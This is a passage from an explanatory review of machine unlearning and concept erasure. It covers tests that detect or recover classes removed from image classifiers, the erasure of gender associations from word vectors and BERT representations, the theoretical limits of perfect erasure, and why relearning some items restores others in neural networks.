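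In this test, the unlearned models treat cars as much less like trucks than a model trained without cars does. The trace of incomplete removal is mostly this reduced similarity, rather than leftover knowledge of cars. A patient with semantic dementia may confuse similar animals and call an elephant a horse, but a classifier that has unlearned cars with SalUn rarely gives them a truck-like score.

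The way each method trains the model may explain this. SalUn gives the removed photographs random labels and changes only the weights that matter most for forgetting them. A random label is "truck" only one time in nine, so this training pushes most cars towards classes they don't resemble. SCRUB trains the model to match the original on the retained classes and to differ from it on cars. The original model probably ranked truck second for many cars, so differing from it may well lower the truck score. Fine-tuning on the retained classes alone includes no training on cars, and many of them shift towards the truck class, as they do in the reference.

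More common tests miss the problem. In a standard membership test, 96% of the photographs SalUn removed passed as data the model had never trained on, close to the reference's 100%. A method that prunes weights before unlearning matched the reference at 100%, although only 11% of its cars passed as trucks. Kodge and colleagues' method gave convincing top answers for cats. But when Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues applied it to a similar network, an average of 65% of the removed images passed as their nearest neighbour, against 94% in the references.

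These tests were probably too narrow because researchers designed them for a different task, as Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) points out in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, a thesis that gives an earlier account of the neighbour test. If a developer removes a random tenth of the training photographs, the reference model can still recognise every class, so no neighbouring class has to take the place of a missing one. On that task, strong membership attacks on the thesis's proposed method did no better than guessing.

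Plots of the representations suggest that some methods suppress cars mainly in the last layer. After SalUn, the cars still formed a fairly distinct cluster, so the earlier layers could probably still separate them from trucks. Fine-tuning moved some of the cars towards the trucks. Learn to Unlearn, a method that trains on altered copies of the removed images, scattered the cars over several clusters.

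An attacker can run the neighbour test without the developer's data. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues trained the original model on one half of the CIFAR-10 training photographs and a single reference model on the other. The reference model classified 83% of cars as trucks, compared with 67% for the original model after fine-tuning and 2% after SalUn. The attacker still needs the classifier's scores and some photographs of cars.

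### Rescaling and tilting the probabilities

The same researchers propose a repair, tilted reweighting, which trains the model to treat cars roughly as a reference would. It starts from the original model's probabilities. Suppose these are 0.90 for car, 0.06 for truck, 0.03 for ship and 0.01 for bird. Leaving out car and dividing the others by their total, 0.10, gives 0.60 for truck, 0.30 for ship and 0.10 for bird.

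Masking the car score would produce the same result, but a reference model, which never trained on cars, puts more of its probability on trucks. One likely reason is that the original model had to learn to tell cars from trucks, so it learned to lower the truck score for cars. The reference model's training didn't require this.

The second step therefore tilts the probabilities towards similar classes. If p(y) is the rescaled probability of class y, s_y is its similarity to the removed class and β is the strength of the tilt, the new probability is

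q(y) = p(y) exp(βs_y) / Σⱼ p(j) exp(βs_j)

With similarities of 1 for truck, 0.3 for ship and 0 for bird, and a strength of 2, the example works out like this:

| Class | Original | Rescaled | exp(βs) | Rescaled × exp(βs) | Tilted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.06 | 0.60 | 7.39 | 4.43 | 0.87 |
| Ship | 0.03 | 0.30 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Bird | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The developer then fine-tunes the model, using the tilted probabilities as soft labels for the photographs of cars and the correct labels for everything else.

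There is a mathematical argument for this formula. The tilt raises the average similarity to a car, weighted by probability, from 0.69 to about 0.90. Of all the sets of probabilities with that new average, the tilted one is closest to the rescaled one, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also prove that increasing the tilt brings the probabilities closer to the reference's until the average similarities match, then moves them away. A tilt that is somewhat too weak or too strong is therefore still better than none.

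The developer doesn't know the reference's average similarity, so the researchers used a tilt strength of 10 throughout. The tilt has a smaller effect than one might expect because their similarity scores are nearly equal. They compare the classes' rows of weights in the last layer, where truck has a cosine similarity to car of 0.937, ship 0.922 and airplane 0.919. After they convert these into scores that add up to 1, the tilt gives truck a relative weight of 0.15, compared with 0.11 if all nine classes counted equally.

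In one series of runs, the model classified 47% of cars as trucks after rescaling alone and 82% after a modest tilt of 10, compared with 90% in the reference. A tilt of 20 raised the figure to 98.6% but cut accuracy on the retained classes from 94% to 78%. The researchers describe the larger tilt as even stronger protection against attacks, but 98.6% is about as far above the reference as 82% is below it, so an attacker who looks for a gap in either direction could still notice it.

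In the main comparison, the repaired models scored 83.6% for cars, 71.3% for 8s and 71.4% for beavers, much closer to the references than any other method. Calculating separate similarities for each photograph worked less well. The researchers think this is because a reference treats nearly all cars alike, so the extra detail only adds noise. When they removed ten CIFAR-100 classes one after another, the average share of images classified as the nearest neighbour fell from 96% for a single class to 87%, perhaps because each removal disturbed the earlier ones.

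The repair doesn't make a model indistinguishable from the reference. In a stronger membership attack, the attacker trains models, applies the same unlearning method to them, and learns how their outputs typically differ from those of retrained models. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, but this attacker was right 71% of the time against tilted reweighting, 72% against SCRUB and 97.5% against SalUn. SCRUB did almost as well as tilted reweighting despite its very low score in the neighbour test, so the two tests evidently detect different traces.

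It is also unclear whether anyone could recover cars from a repaired model. In the plots, the repaired model's cars merge with the trucks, which suggests that the representations changed as well as the scores. But Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues don't report trying to retrain the repaired model to recognise cars.

### Relearning a class from random points

Some unlearning methods, such as masking, only hide a class. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) test how easily an attacker could undo such a removal without any photographs. The attacker has the unlearned model's weights and knows which class is missing, but does not have the training data or the original model.

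The attacker works with the last layer. For CIFAR-10, the audit goes as follows:

1. Generate random points in the space of representations, and see how the last layer classifies them. Continue until there are 500,000 points for each of the nine retained classes.
2. For each class, keep the 500 points with the highest confidence as artificial examples of that class.
3. Take the 500 points with the lowest confidence from each class and relabel all 4,500 of them as cars.
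4. Train the last layer on these artificial examples, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and test it on real photographs.

The random points don't need to look like cars. Suppose s is an artificial car and z is the representation of a real one. A training step on s moves the car row of weights towards s and the truck row away from it. The gap between the car and truck logits for the real car then changes by

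η (1 − p_car + p_truck) s·z

where η is the learning rate and the probabilities are those the model gives for s. The factor in front of s·z is positive, so the gap grows whenever s and z point in broadly the same direction. On average, it is enough for the artificial cars to lean slightly towards the real ones.

This explains how the audit can work, but doesn't predict when it will. One unlearning method, Bad Teacher, trains the model to imitate a deliberately incompetent network on the removed photographs. With this method, the average artificial example pointed slightly away from the average real one for all ten classes, but the audit still recovered nearly all of them almost completely. The formula covers only one step, while the audit takes many and also trains on artificial examples of the retained classes.

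Dehghani and colleagues summarise the outcome in a relearning score, the harmonic mean 2RF/(R + F), where F is the rise in accuracy on the removed class and R is 1 minus any fall in accuracy on the retained classes. If accuracy on cars rises by 60 percentage points and accuracy on the other classes falls by 4, the score is 0.74. A classifier that labelled almost everything a car would recognise all the cars but lose perhaps 95 points on the other classes, and score only 0.10.

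Reference models that had never seen the missing class still recognised an average of 33% of it after the audit, and 69% for one class. If a reference model is unsure about cars, some cars will fall in the low-confidence regions that the audit relabels, which may explain these scores. An unlearned model's score is therefore evidence that it was once trained on the class only to the extent that it exceeds the reference score.

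The next table shows these results beside those of the neighbour test. The two groups each trained their own models and may have used different versions of some methods, so small differences between their results don't mean much.

| Method | Cars that pass as trucks | Relearning score for cars | Accuracy on the removed class after the audit, average of ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 90.1% | 0.22 | 33% |
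| Fine-tuning on the retained classes | 76.7% | 0.23 | 32% |
| SCRUB | 9.7% | 0.34 | 33% |
| Learn to Unlearn | 24.0% | 0.68 | 59% |
| Gradient ascent | 17.1% | 0.76 | 57% |
| SalUn | 6.5% | 0.76 | 81% |
| Random labels | 35.2% | 0.80 | 72% |
| DELETE | not tested | 0.97 | 95% |
| Bad Teacher | not tested | 0.98 | 96% |

SCRUB shows that a removal can be easy to detect even when the class is hard to recover. An attacker who runs the neighbour test can easily tell that a SCRUB model once trained on cars, but the audit recovers cars from it only slightly better than from a model that never trained on them. SalUn does badly on both tests. None of the methods in the table is hard to detect but easy to reverse. Tilted reweighting could prove to be one, since it comes close to the reference in the neighbour test and nobody has audited it.

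DELETE masks the removed class's score and trains the model to reproduce the remaining probabilities, which is essentially the repair's rescaling step without the tilt. The audit recovered 95% of the removed class after DELETE, which is a reason for caution about the repair. The tilt may make recovery harder by merging cars with trucks, or it may change only the scores.

### Whether the old structure survives

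Dehghani and colleagues take high scores as a sign that the unlearned model has kept much of the class's structure. In a plot of the Bad Teacher model's representations, for example, the removed horse images still form a compact group. When unlearning combines gradient ascent on the removed images with ordinary training on the rest, the horse images scatter across other classes, and the audit recovers only 11% of them.

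But unlearning could also create a new way to identify the class. Bad Teacher trains the model to make low-confidence predictions for cars in particular. The model's average confidence was 23% for cars it assigned to another class and 98% for photographs it classified correctly. The audit then relabels exactly the points with low-confidence predictions, so some of what it recovers may be the mark that unlearning left on cars, rather than what the model originally learned about them. Either would be a trace of the class, but the mark left by unlearning needn't contain any information about features such as wheels or windscreens.

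Removing the car output does little to prevent recovery. In a test on horses, Dehghani and colleagues replaced the missing row of weights with random numbers and reran the audit. It recovered 99% of the horses from Bad Teacher, 95% from DELETE and 90% from SalUn, compared with 49% from the reference. For SCRUB, the figure fell from 36% to 17%.

The ranking of methods depends on the dataset. SCRUB and SalUn swap places on CIFAR-100, where the audit recovered an average of 75% of the removed class after SCRUB and 36% after SalUn, compared with 47% for the references. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, only two of the ten methods exceeded the references' average of 39%. Dehghani and colleagues emphasise the largest excess over the reference for any single class. This is a reasonable way to look for worst cases, but it makes removed classes look more recoverable than the averages do.

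The references may not always be a reliable standard either. When the researchers used a larger network, a vision transformer, on Tiny ImageNet, the audit recovered 85% of the classes that the references had supposedly never been trained on. These models reached about 88% accuracy on the retained classes, which would be surprising without earlier training on a larger collection of photographs. If that collection included the removed classes, the references had been trained on them too.

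A real attacker might also do worse than the audit. The researchers used a held-out validation set to decide when to stop training. If that set contained real photographs, an attacker without any would have to choose the stopping point another way. The audit is less reliable when several classes are removed at once, because there is no way to tell which low-confidence points should represent which class. With five classes removed from CIFAR-100, it recovered nothing from DELETE, but with ten it recovered 16.5%. A failed audit is also weak evidence of erasure, because the audit retrains only the last layer.

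### Slightly altered photographs

An attacker can also look for leftover information by testing images close to the removed photographs. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, add small random changes to a removed photograph and measure how often the unlearned model and a retrained one still classify it correctly. They call the ratio of the two rates residual knowledge. If the unlearned model classifies 60 of 100 altered copies correctly and the retrained model 40, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 suggests that the unlearned model retains some information about the photograph.

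The main experiments removed half the photographs of one class, so they test what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, not the removal of a concept. (If a whole class were missing, the retrained model would almost never give the right answer, and dividing by a number close to zero would make the ratio hard to interpret.)

On CIFAR-10, changes too small for a person to notice revealed residual knowledge of more than 7% of the removed photographs. Fine-tuning on the retained data left the ratio about as high as in the original model. Gradient ascent lowered it below 1 even for unaltered photographs, so the model was worse at recognising them than one that had never trained on them. On a small dataset with five classes, a method based on a linear approximation of the network came close to the retrained model on the usual accuracy and membership tests, but its ratio stayed above 1.

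Hsu and colleagues propose a repair that continues training on the retained data while raising the model's error on altered copies of the removed photographs. On CIFAR-10 it kept the ratio near 1 for very small changes and pushed it below 1 for larger ones. They consider a ratio below 1 more tolerable because the model can then no longer recognise the photographs, but a low ratio can still reveal that they were removed.

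Their relearning times support the same conclusion. A retrained model needed about 17 passes through the removed photographs to reach roughly the original model's error on them, while the repaired model and SCRUB still hadn't reached it after 30. Fast relearning is the better-known sign that a model has seen the data before, but unusually slow relearning can be one too. A model that learns some photographs more slowly than a model that never saw them has probably been trained against them.

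Hsu and colleagues also prove that unlearned and retrained models can disagree about slightly altered inputs even if the unlearning method satisfies the formal standard with parameters ε and δ. They call this disagreement inevitable, which seems too strong because they prove only a lower bound on its probability. That bound is never more than 2δ/(1 − e^−ε), which is about 3 in 100,000 for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The proof also assumes that the two models agree on at most half of all possible inputs.

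### An attacker who doesn't know the class

In both the neighbour test and the relearning audit, the attacker knows which class was removed. This is reasonable for a developer checking a removal, but it is one of the main things an adversary would have to find out.

An attacker could probably turn the neighbour test into a search for the removed class. A model trained on the nine retained classes is a valid reference for anything outside those classes, including cars, buses and camels. The attacker could show photographs of a thousand kinds of object to the unlearned model and to a few such references, and look for the kinds whose scores differ most. If SalUn had removed cars, the unlearned model's truck scores for cars should be far lower than the references' scores. Its truck scores might be somewhat lower for buses and about the same for camels. This would suggest what the developer removed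 and which other concepts it was close to. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues don't report such a search, so it isn't clear how many false alarms it would produce.

The relearning audit uses the class's name mainly to decide which output to train. An attacker could instead add an unnamed output, train it on the low-confidence points and see which photographs activate it. But the new output might respond to anything unfamiliar. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so the tests couldn't distinguish a car detector from a detector for "none of the other nine". Testing the new output on buses and camels would help distinguish them. If it responded to camels as strongly as to cars, the attacker would have recovered very little about cars.

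All of these searches need photographs of the missing class. An attacker without them could only study how the model treats the remaining classes, for example whether it gives photographs of trucks an unusually low score for "ship". The neighbour test uses photographs of retained classes only to set its cut-off, and the relearning audit uses them only to check that accuracy on those classes hasn't fallen. Neither measures whether the removal changed how the retained classes relate to one another.

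## Erased attributes in the distances between words

The relations among retained items matter most when a developer removes an attribute that many of them share, such as the gender associations of words. Every word stays in the vocabulary, so the adversary tries to work out which words used to have the attribute, rather than to identify a missing item like the zebra.

A word vector represents a word as a list of numbers, often 300. Training sets these numbers according to which words appear near one another in a large collection of text, so words with similar contexts get similar vectors. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found that vectors trained on Google News also contained the stereotype in their title. They worried that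 a search engine using such vectors might rank a male computer science student's page above a female student's otherwise identical page.

### Removing one direction

Their remedy starts with ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son". Each pair gives a difference between two vectors, and the main direction that these differences share is the gender direction, g. If w is the vector of a word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", its gender component is the dot product w·g. The method subtracts this component:

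w′ = w − (w·g)g

It then rescales the result to length 1. A further step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word is equally close to both.

To see what this does to the similarity of two neutral words, write their vectors as w = ag + w⊥ and v = bg + v⊥, where a and b are the gender components and w⊥ and v⊥ are perpendicular to g. Their dot product is

w·v = ab + w⊥·v⊥

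The subtraction removes only ab, the product of the two words' gender components, from their dot product. For 327 occupations, Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average absolute gender component of 0.08. Two words with components of that size lose 0.0064 from a dot product that can range from −1 to 1, and the rescaling makes a similarly small difference. Most pairs therefore stay about as similar as they were, but pairs with strong gender components can change much more. For example, removing the gender direction took away 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball".

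For an invented example with two coordinates, let the first be gender. Nurse is at (−0.4, −0.8), receptionist at (−0.3, −0.9) and captain at (0.4, 0.8). Setting the first coordinate to zero changes the dot products as follows:

| | Nurse and receptionist | Nurse and captain | Receptionist and captain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.84 | −0.80 | −0.84 |
| After | 0.72 | −0.64 | −0.72 |

The second coordinate still puts nurse and receptionist on one side and captain on the other. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 would turn these values into −1, −1 and 1, which separates the words more cleanly. This coordinate might reflect whether a word appears mostly in texts about care and offices or in texts about ships and sport. If that difference correlates with gender in the training text, the second coordinate can stand in for the one the developer removed.

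The removal should also be easy to detect. Tens of thousands of neutral words now have a component of exactly zero in one direction, while ordinary vectors would vary in all 300 dimensions. Words such as "she" and "he" still differ along that direction, so an adversary who found it could probably tell from the vectors alone that someone had removed gender.

### What the neighbours give away

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much of the original gender association an adversary could recover. They examined the method above and a second one, GN-GloVe, which trains new vectors and pushes most of the gender information into the last coordinate so that a developer can drop that coordinate. They left out words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother".

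First they took the 500 words with the strongest male association and the 500 with the strongest female association, and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters using only their vectors. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly associated words and tested it on 4,000 others. Finally, they measured the share of male-associated words among each word's nearest neighbours, and how well that share correlated with the word's original gender component.

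| Test | Google News vectors | After Bolukbasi and colleagues' method | Ordinary GloVe vectors | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy on new words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Neighbour correlation, whole vocabulary | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

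After the gender direction was deleted, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it still had neighbours such as "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction is a good way to measure a word's gender association but doesn't determine it, so deleting the direction mostly hides the association.

The adversary in these tests used the original vectors to choose the words and to label them "male" or "female". The clustering algorithm didn't see the labels, but it received only the 1,000 words most strongly associated with gender. Given the whole vocabulary, it might well have split it by topic instead. For gender, an adversary could easily replace the information from the original vectors, because anyone who reads a cluster containing "petite" and "sassy" can guess what it represents. This would be harder for an adversary who didn't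 know which attribute was missing or didn't recognise its stereotypes.

The strength of the effect also depends on the vectors. *Double-Hard Debias* (2020) reports clustering accuracies of only 59.0% to 68.1% for a version of Bolukbasi and colleagues' method on GloVe vectors, depending on the number of words.

### Moving the neighbours

One response is to change the neighbourhoods directly. In *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*, Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues (2020) search each neutral word's 100 nearest neighbours for those where the gender direction accounts for more than 5% of the similarity. Their method pushes the word away from these neighbours and reduces its own gender component. A third term, with three quarters of the total weight, keeps the word near its original position to preserve its meaning.

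They then measured how many close neighbours were still close because of gender, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 3%, the score was 0.115 for ordinary GloVe vectors, 0.069 after Bolukbasi and colleagues' method and 0.040 after their own. Scores on standard tests of word similarity hardly changed. However, both the method and the measure use the gender direction to identify neighbours that are close because of gender. They would miss two words that are close because of another coordinate that correlates with gender, like the second coordinate in the example.

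*Double-Hard Debias* reduced clustering accuracy to between 51.5% and 59.5%, where 50% is chance. But *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) found that words such as "schoolteacher" and "housekeeper" were still near "nurse" after Double-Hard Debias. With that paper's own method, the neighbours of "nurse" included "clinic", "hospital" and "patient".

### Blocking every linear reader

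Another response is to learn which directions to delete instead of choosing them by hand. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) train a linear classifier to separate male-associated from female-associated words, delete the direction it uses, and train a new classifier on what remains. After ten rounds, a linear classifier could sort the words with 54.4% accuracy. Deleting ten directions taken from pairs such as "she" and "he" left accuracy at 80.7%, so gender must have been spread over directions that those pairs did not capture.

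After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, and the clusters no longer matched gender. But a small neural network still classified 85.0% of the words correctly. The type of nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg used did no better than chance, so one failed attack is weak evidence that gender has been removed. The neighbours changed less than the clusters did. For professions, the correlation between the original gender association and the share of gender-associated neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

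Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, deleted a single direction, the one between the average male-associated and the average female-associated vector. This prevented linear classifiers from recovering gender about as well as repeated deletion did, and it changed other words' neighbours less.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average vector. The "if" part has a short proof. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector. For any convex loss, the usual kind in training, the average loss over the group is at least the loss at that average score. If all groups share one average vector, they also share one average score, so the classifier can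 do no better than give everyone that score.

LEACE makes the averages equal in three steps. It rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions, deletes the directions that correlate with the attribute, and undoes the rescaling. Of all the linear edits that equalise the averages, LEACE moves the vectors least. It deleted 17 dimensions to remove part-of-speech information from BERT, a language model, whereas the repeated method had deleted 360 and still not finished.

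LEACE also removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, so that linear classifiers could only guess whether a biography described a man or a woman when tested across all the biographies. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted people's professions from the representations fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the average gap between its success rates for men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. However, when Belrose and colleagues retrained this linear classifier on the erased representations, the gap rose again to 0.158, even though the classifier was trained only to predict professions.

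### Equal averages can hide a difference

The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose one coordinate is 1 or −1, equally often, for female-associated words and always 0 for male-associated ones. Both groups average 0, so a linear classifier can't use the coordinate to tell them apart. But squaring the coordinate gives 1 for every female-associated word and 0 for every male-associated one, and a small neural network can learn a similar function.

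He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, using celebrity photographs labelled for attributes such as smiling. They measured how often an attacker gave a higher score to a random photograph with the attribute than to one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After LEACE, a linear attacker scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the method, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, linear attackers scored 0.538 to 0.554, while small neural networks scored 0.863 to 0.903. Checking the erasure only with a linear classifier would have missed nearly all of what remained.

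### A chest tube and a collapsed lung

An erased attribute can also be recovered from information that the developer wants to keep. He and colleagues imagine a hospital that shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect collapsed lungs, but wants to hide whether a patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. In the 19,237 X-rays they used, 88% of those with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without a tube. Someone who knows only the diagnosis can therefore guess who had a tube, with a score of 0.886.

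He and colleagues call such guessing imputation, and don't count it as a leak because it needs no access to the representations. They count as a leak only what the representations add among patients with the same diagnosis. After LEACE, an attacker scored 0.771 among such patients, when representations that added nothing would have given 0.5. An attacker who saw only the representations scored 0.804, which might look safe because the diagnosis alone would give more.

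They also proved that this kind of erasure can't avoid a leak if the representations remain useful to linear readers. Take a linear score for detecting collapsed lungs. Suppose a collapsed lung raises it by d on average, with or without a tube. For patients with healthy lungs, let the average score be m₁ with a tube and m₀ without. Over all patients, the averages are m₁ + 0.88d with a tube and m₀ + 0.11d without. LEACE makes these two averages equal, so

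m₁ − m₀ = −0.77d

Among patients with the same diagnosis, those with a tube must now score lower. This difference disappears only if d is zero, and then the score can't detect collapsed lungs. So the erasure can create a new trace of the attribute, much as SalUn made cars look less like trucks than they do to a classifier that never trained on cars.

Erasure lowered the score of a linear detector of collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, and collapsed lungs became harder to detect in patients who had a tube. He and colleagues therefore changed LEACE to equalise the averages only among patients with the same diagnosis. This raised the detector's score to 0.865 and left the attacker's score about the same, at 0.767. An older method, which subtracts the overall difference between patients with and without a tube, was worse than no erasure at all. It raised a neural-network attacker's within-diagnosis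 score by between 0.066 and 0.142.

The X-ray results cover a single pair of attributes, and each round of testing had only 34 images with a tube and no collapsed lung. Most of the 85 pairs of face attributes were weakly related, and for those pairs the modified method made little difference. The conflict seems to matter mainly when the attribute and the useful information are closely linked.

### What perfect erasure costs

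A developer could instead try to block every reader, linear or not. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper limit on how much information can survive this. Let X be the original representation, A the attribute and Z the erased representation. Perfect erasure means I(Z; A) = 0, so that Z carries no information about A. For representations that fully reveal the attribute to begin with, the limit is

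I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

where H(X | A) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who already knows A.

In a vocabulary of four equally common words, "waitress", "waiter", "actress" and "actor", identifying a word takes two bits of information, one for gender and one for the job. A developer can give "waitress" and "waiter" one shared vector, and "actress" and "actor" another. This removes gender completely and keeps the one bit for the job, which is the most the limit allows.

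Giving the male and female words for each job the same vector hides gender here because both genders have the same mix of jobs. Suppose instead that three quarters of the female words in the text are "waitress", while the male words are still evenly split. The shared vector for waiting tables would then be more likely to represent a woman. To hide this, the developer could give a third of the waitresses the actors' vector, which makes both genders evenly split but loses some information about jobs. The more strongly an attribute is linked to the other information in the vectors, the more of that information must be removed to hide it.

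In tests on synthetic data, LEACE and repeated deletion kept much of the other information but leaked the attribute. Two earlier nonlinear methods hid the attribute but lost much of the other information. The method proposed in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* reached the theoretical limit for perfect erasure when the groups had matching distributions. However, it requires those distributions, which had to be estimated for real text representations.

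Belrose and colleagues suspect that blocking all nonlinear readers would damage the representation unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still describes the problem as largely open.

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) report considerable practical progress. They train a series of small networks, each of which further reduces the statistical dependence between the representation and the attribute. On a version of BERT trained further for each task, nonlinear classifiers could still recover race or gender at 12 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best earlier methods, but only at close to chance after the new one. This is good evidence that the method works against the classifiers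 they tried, but it doesn't prove that it works against all possible ones.

The loss of accuracy from erasing an attribute depended on the model. With representations from a DeepSeek language model, Akbari and colleagues could erase gender from biographies with only a mild loss of accuracy about professions, as long as the method had the profession labels. With BERT the loss was larger. They conclude that the loss may partly reflect how a particular model has entangled two attributes, and not necessarily a link between them in the world. The loss also grew when they used a skewed sample, in which one group wrote most of the happy tweets and the other most of the sad ones.

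Even perfect erasure protects only against an adversary who knows nothing else. He and colleagues give an example that amounts to tossing two fair coins and announcing only whether they match. By itself, the announcement reveals nothing about the second coin, but anyone who has seen the first coin can work out how the second landed.

### Leak or legitimate knowledge

Whether a surviving association counts as a leak depends on what the developer meant to remove. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "mathematician" and "geometry" both have strong male associations, but would be similar anyway because mathematicians do geometry. Ravfogel and colleagues likewise note of their own results that "chemist" may still have many male-associated neighbours after the erasure because it is close to other scientific professions. The neighbour correlation of 0.734 therefore reflects both leftover gender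 information and ordinary knowledge about jobs, and doesn't show how much there is of each.

The hospital decided in advance that others may know the diagnosis, so it can define a leak as anything revealed beyond what follows from the diagnosis. Word vectors have many uses, so there is no single permitted fact from which to define a leak.

Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, changed the training text instead of the vectors. They randomly swapped gendered words such as "she" and "he", did the same with matched pairs of first names, and trained new vectors on the result. Nurses in this text still work in hospitals, but are as likely to be "he" as "she". Words that had been strongly associated with one gender now clustered by gender much less, and cluster purity fell by 49%. If the clusters had come only from what the jobs have in common, the swap should have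 made little difference. So at least part of what Gonen and Goldberg recovered was probably a trace of gendered language.

This reference depends on what counts as part of gender. The zebra classifier required no such choice, because leaving out zebras just means leaving out the photographs of them. Gender affects far more of a text than its pronouns and names. A text about nurses might mention low pay or caring for children, and these could be facts about the job, effects of who usually does it, or both. Someone who counts them as part of gender would need a different training text and would find more leaks in the same vectors.

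## Why relearning some items brings back others

In the tests on word vectors, the adversary only read what remained after the removal. An auditor can also train a model on some of the removed items and check whether the others come back. Researchers studied this kind of recovery in people and small neural networks long before anyone tried to make a language model forget.

### Half a keyboard

Stone, Hunkin and Hornby (2001), in *Predicting spontaneous recovery of memory*, had people learn where the letters were on a scrambled keyboard. After a period of forgetting, they relearned some of the positions, and their memory for the other letters improved too. Learning something new instead led to less recovery. Knowing one letter's position does little more than rule out that key for the others, so guesswork probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

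A patient known as EE, who had trouble getting from written words to their meanings after a brain injury, improved in a similar way. In 1989, Coltheart and Byng reported retraining EE on 12 of 24 words containing "-ough", such as "bough" and "cough", using cards that pictured the words' meanings. EE went from reading four of the 12 treated words correctly to reading all of them, and from one to seven of the 12 untreated words. In a second study with other words, EE's reading was stable before and after the therapy, so natural healing is unlikely to explain the improvement.

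The effect doesn't always appear. Some patients relearned the treated words without improving on the others, and some studies of relearning found no recovery. Showing people part of a list they have learned can even make them worse at recalling the rest, which psychologists call part-set cueing inhibition.

### Two items that share two weights

Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, explain the recovery with a simple network whose single output is the dot product w·x of its weights w and an input x. Each item pairs an input with a target output. The network learns two items, forgets both when its weights drift at random, and then relearns the second. The effect on the first item depends on the angle θ between the two inputs.

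Suppose both inputs have length 1, and call the drift v. The error on item 1 is then v·x₁ and the error on item 2 is v·x₂. The smallest change that corrects item 2 subtracts (v·x₂)x₂ from the weights. Since x₁·x₂ = cos θ, the error left on item 1 is

v·x₁ − (v·x₂) cos θ

If the drift is equally likely to go in any direction, (v·x₁)² and (v·x₂)² have the same average, s, and the product of the two errors has an average of s cos θ. The expected squared error on item 1 after relearning item 2 is therefore

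s − 2s cos²θ + s cos²θ = s(1 − cos²θ)

Relearning one item removes a fraction cos²θ of the expected squared error on the other, where θ is the angle between their inputs. If the cosine is 0.8, that fraction is 64%. If the inputs are at right angles, relearning one item doesn't reduce the expected error on the other.

For example, let the inputs for items 1 and 2 be (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the learned weights (2, 1). The targets are then 2 and 2.2. Suppose the weights drift to (2.5, 1.5), so the outputs become 2.5 and 2.9. Retraining on item 2 alone until its output is correct moves the weights to (1.94, 1.08). The output for item 1 becomes 1.94, so its error falls from 0.5 to 0.06.

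Relearning item 2 also improves the first output because the same drift caused both errors, and similar inputs tend to produce errors in the same direction. But it helps only on average. If the weights had drifted to (2, 1.5), the first output would still have been exactly right, and relearning item 2 would have made it wrong.

With two weights and random items, relearning some items helps the others 68% of the time. Stone and Jupp proved that the chance of this is always above 50%, and that it approaches 100% as the network grows if the numbers of relearned and untouched items grow in proportion to the number of weights. If a network has n weights and relearns n₂ random items, the squared error on the others falls by n₂/n on average. Relearning 90 items therefore removes an average of 90% of that error in a network with 100 weights and 9% in one with 1,000.

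Relearning one item can bring back another even if neither contains any information about the other. Stone and Jupp give the example of someone who has forgotten both French and how to ride a unicycle. If the same neurons stored both, relearning to unicycle could improve the person's French. *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (1998) calls such an improvement recovery because, unlike generalisation, it depends on traces of the original learning, so a network that never learned the items would have nothing to recover. In the paper's experiments, networks recovered more when their weights moved further back towards the values they had after the original learning.

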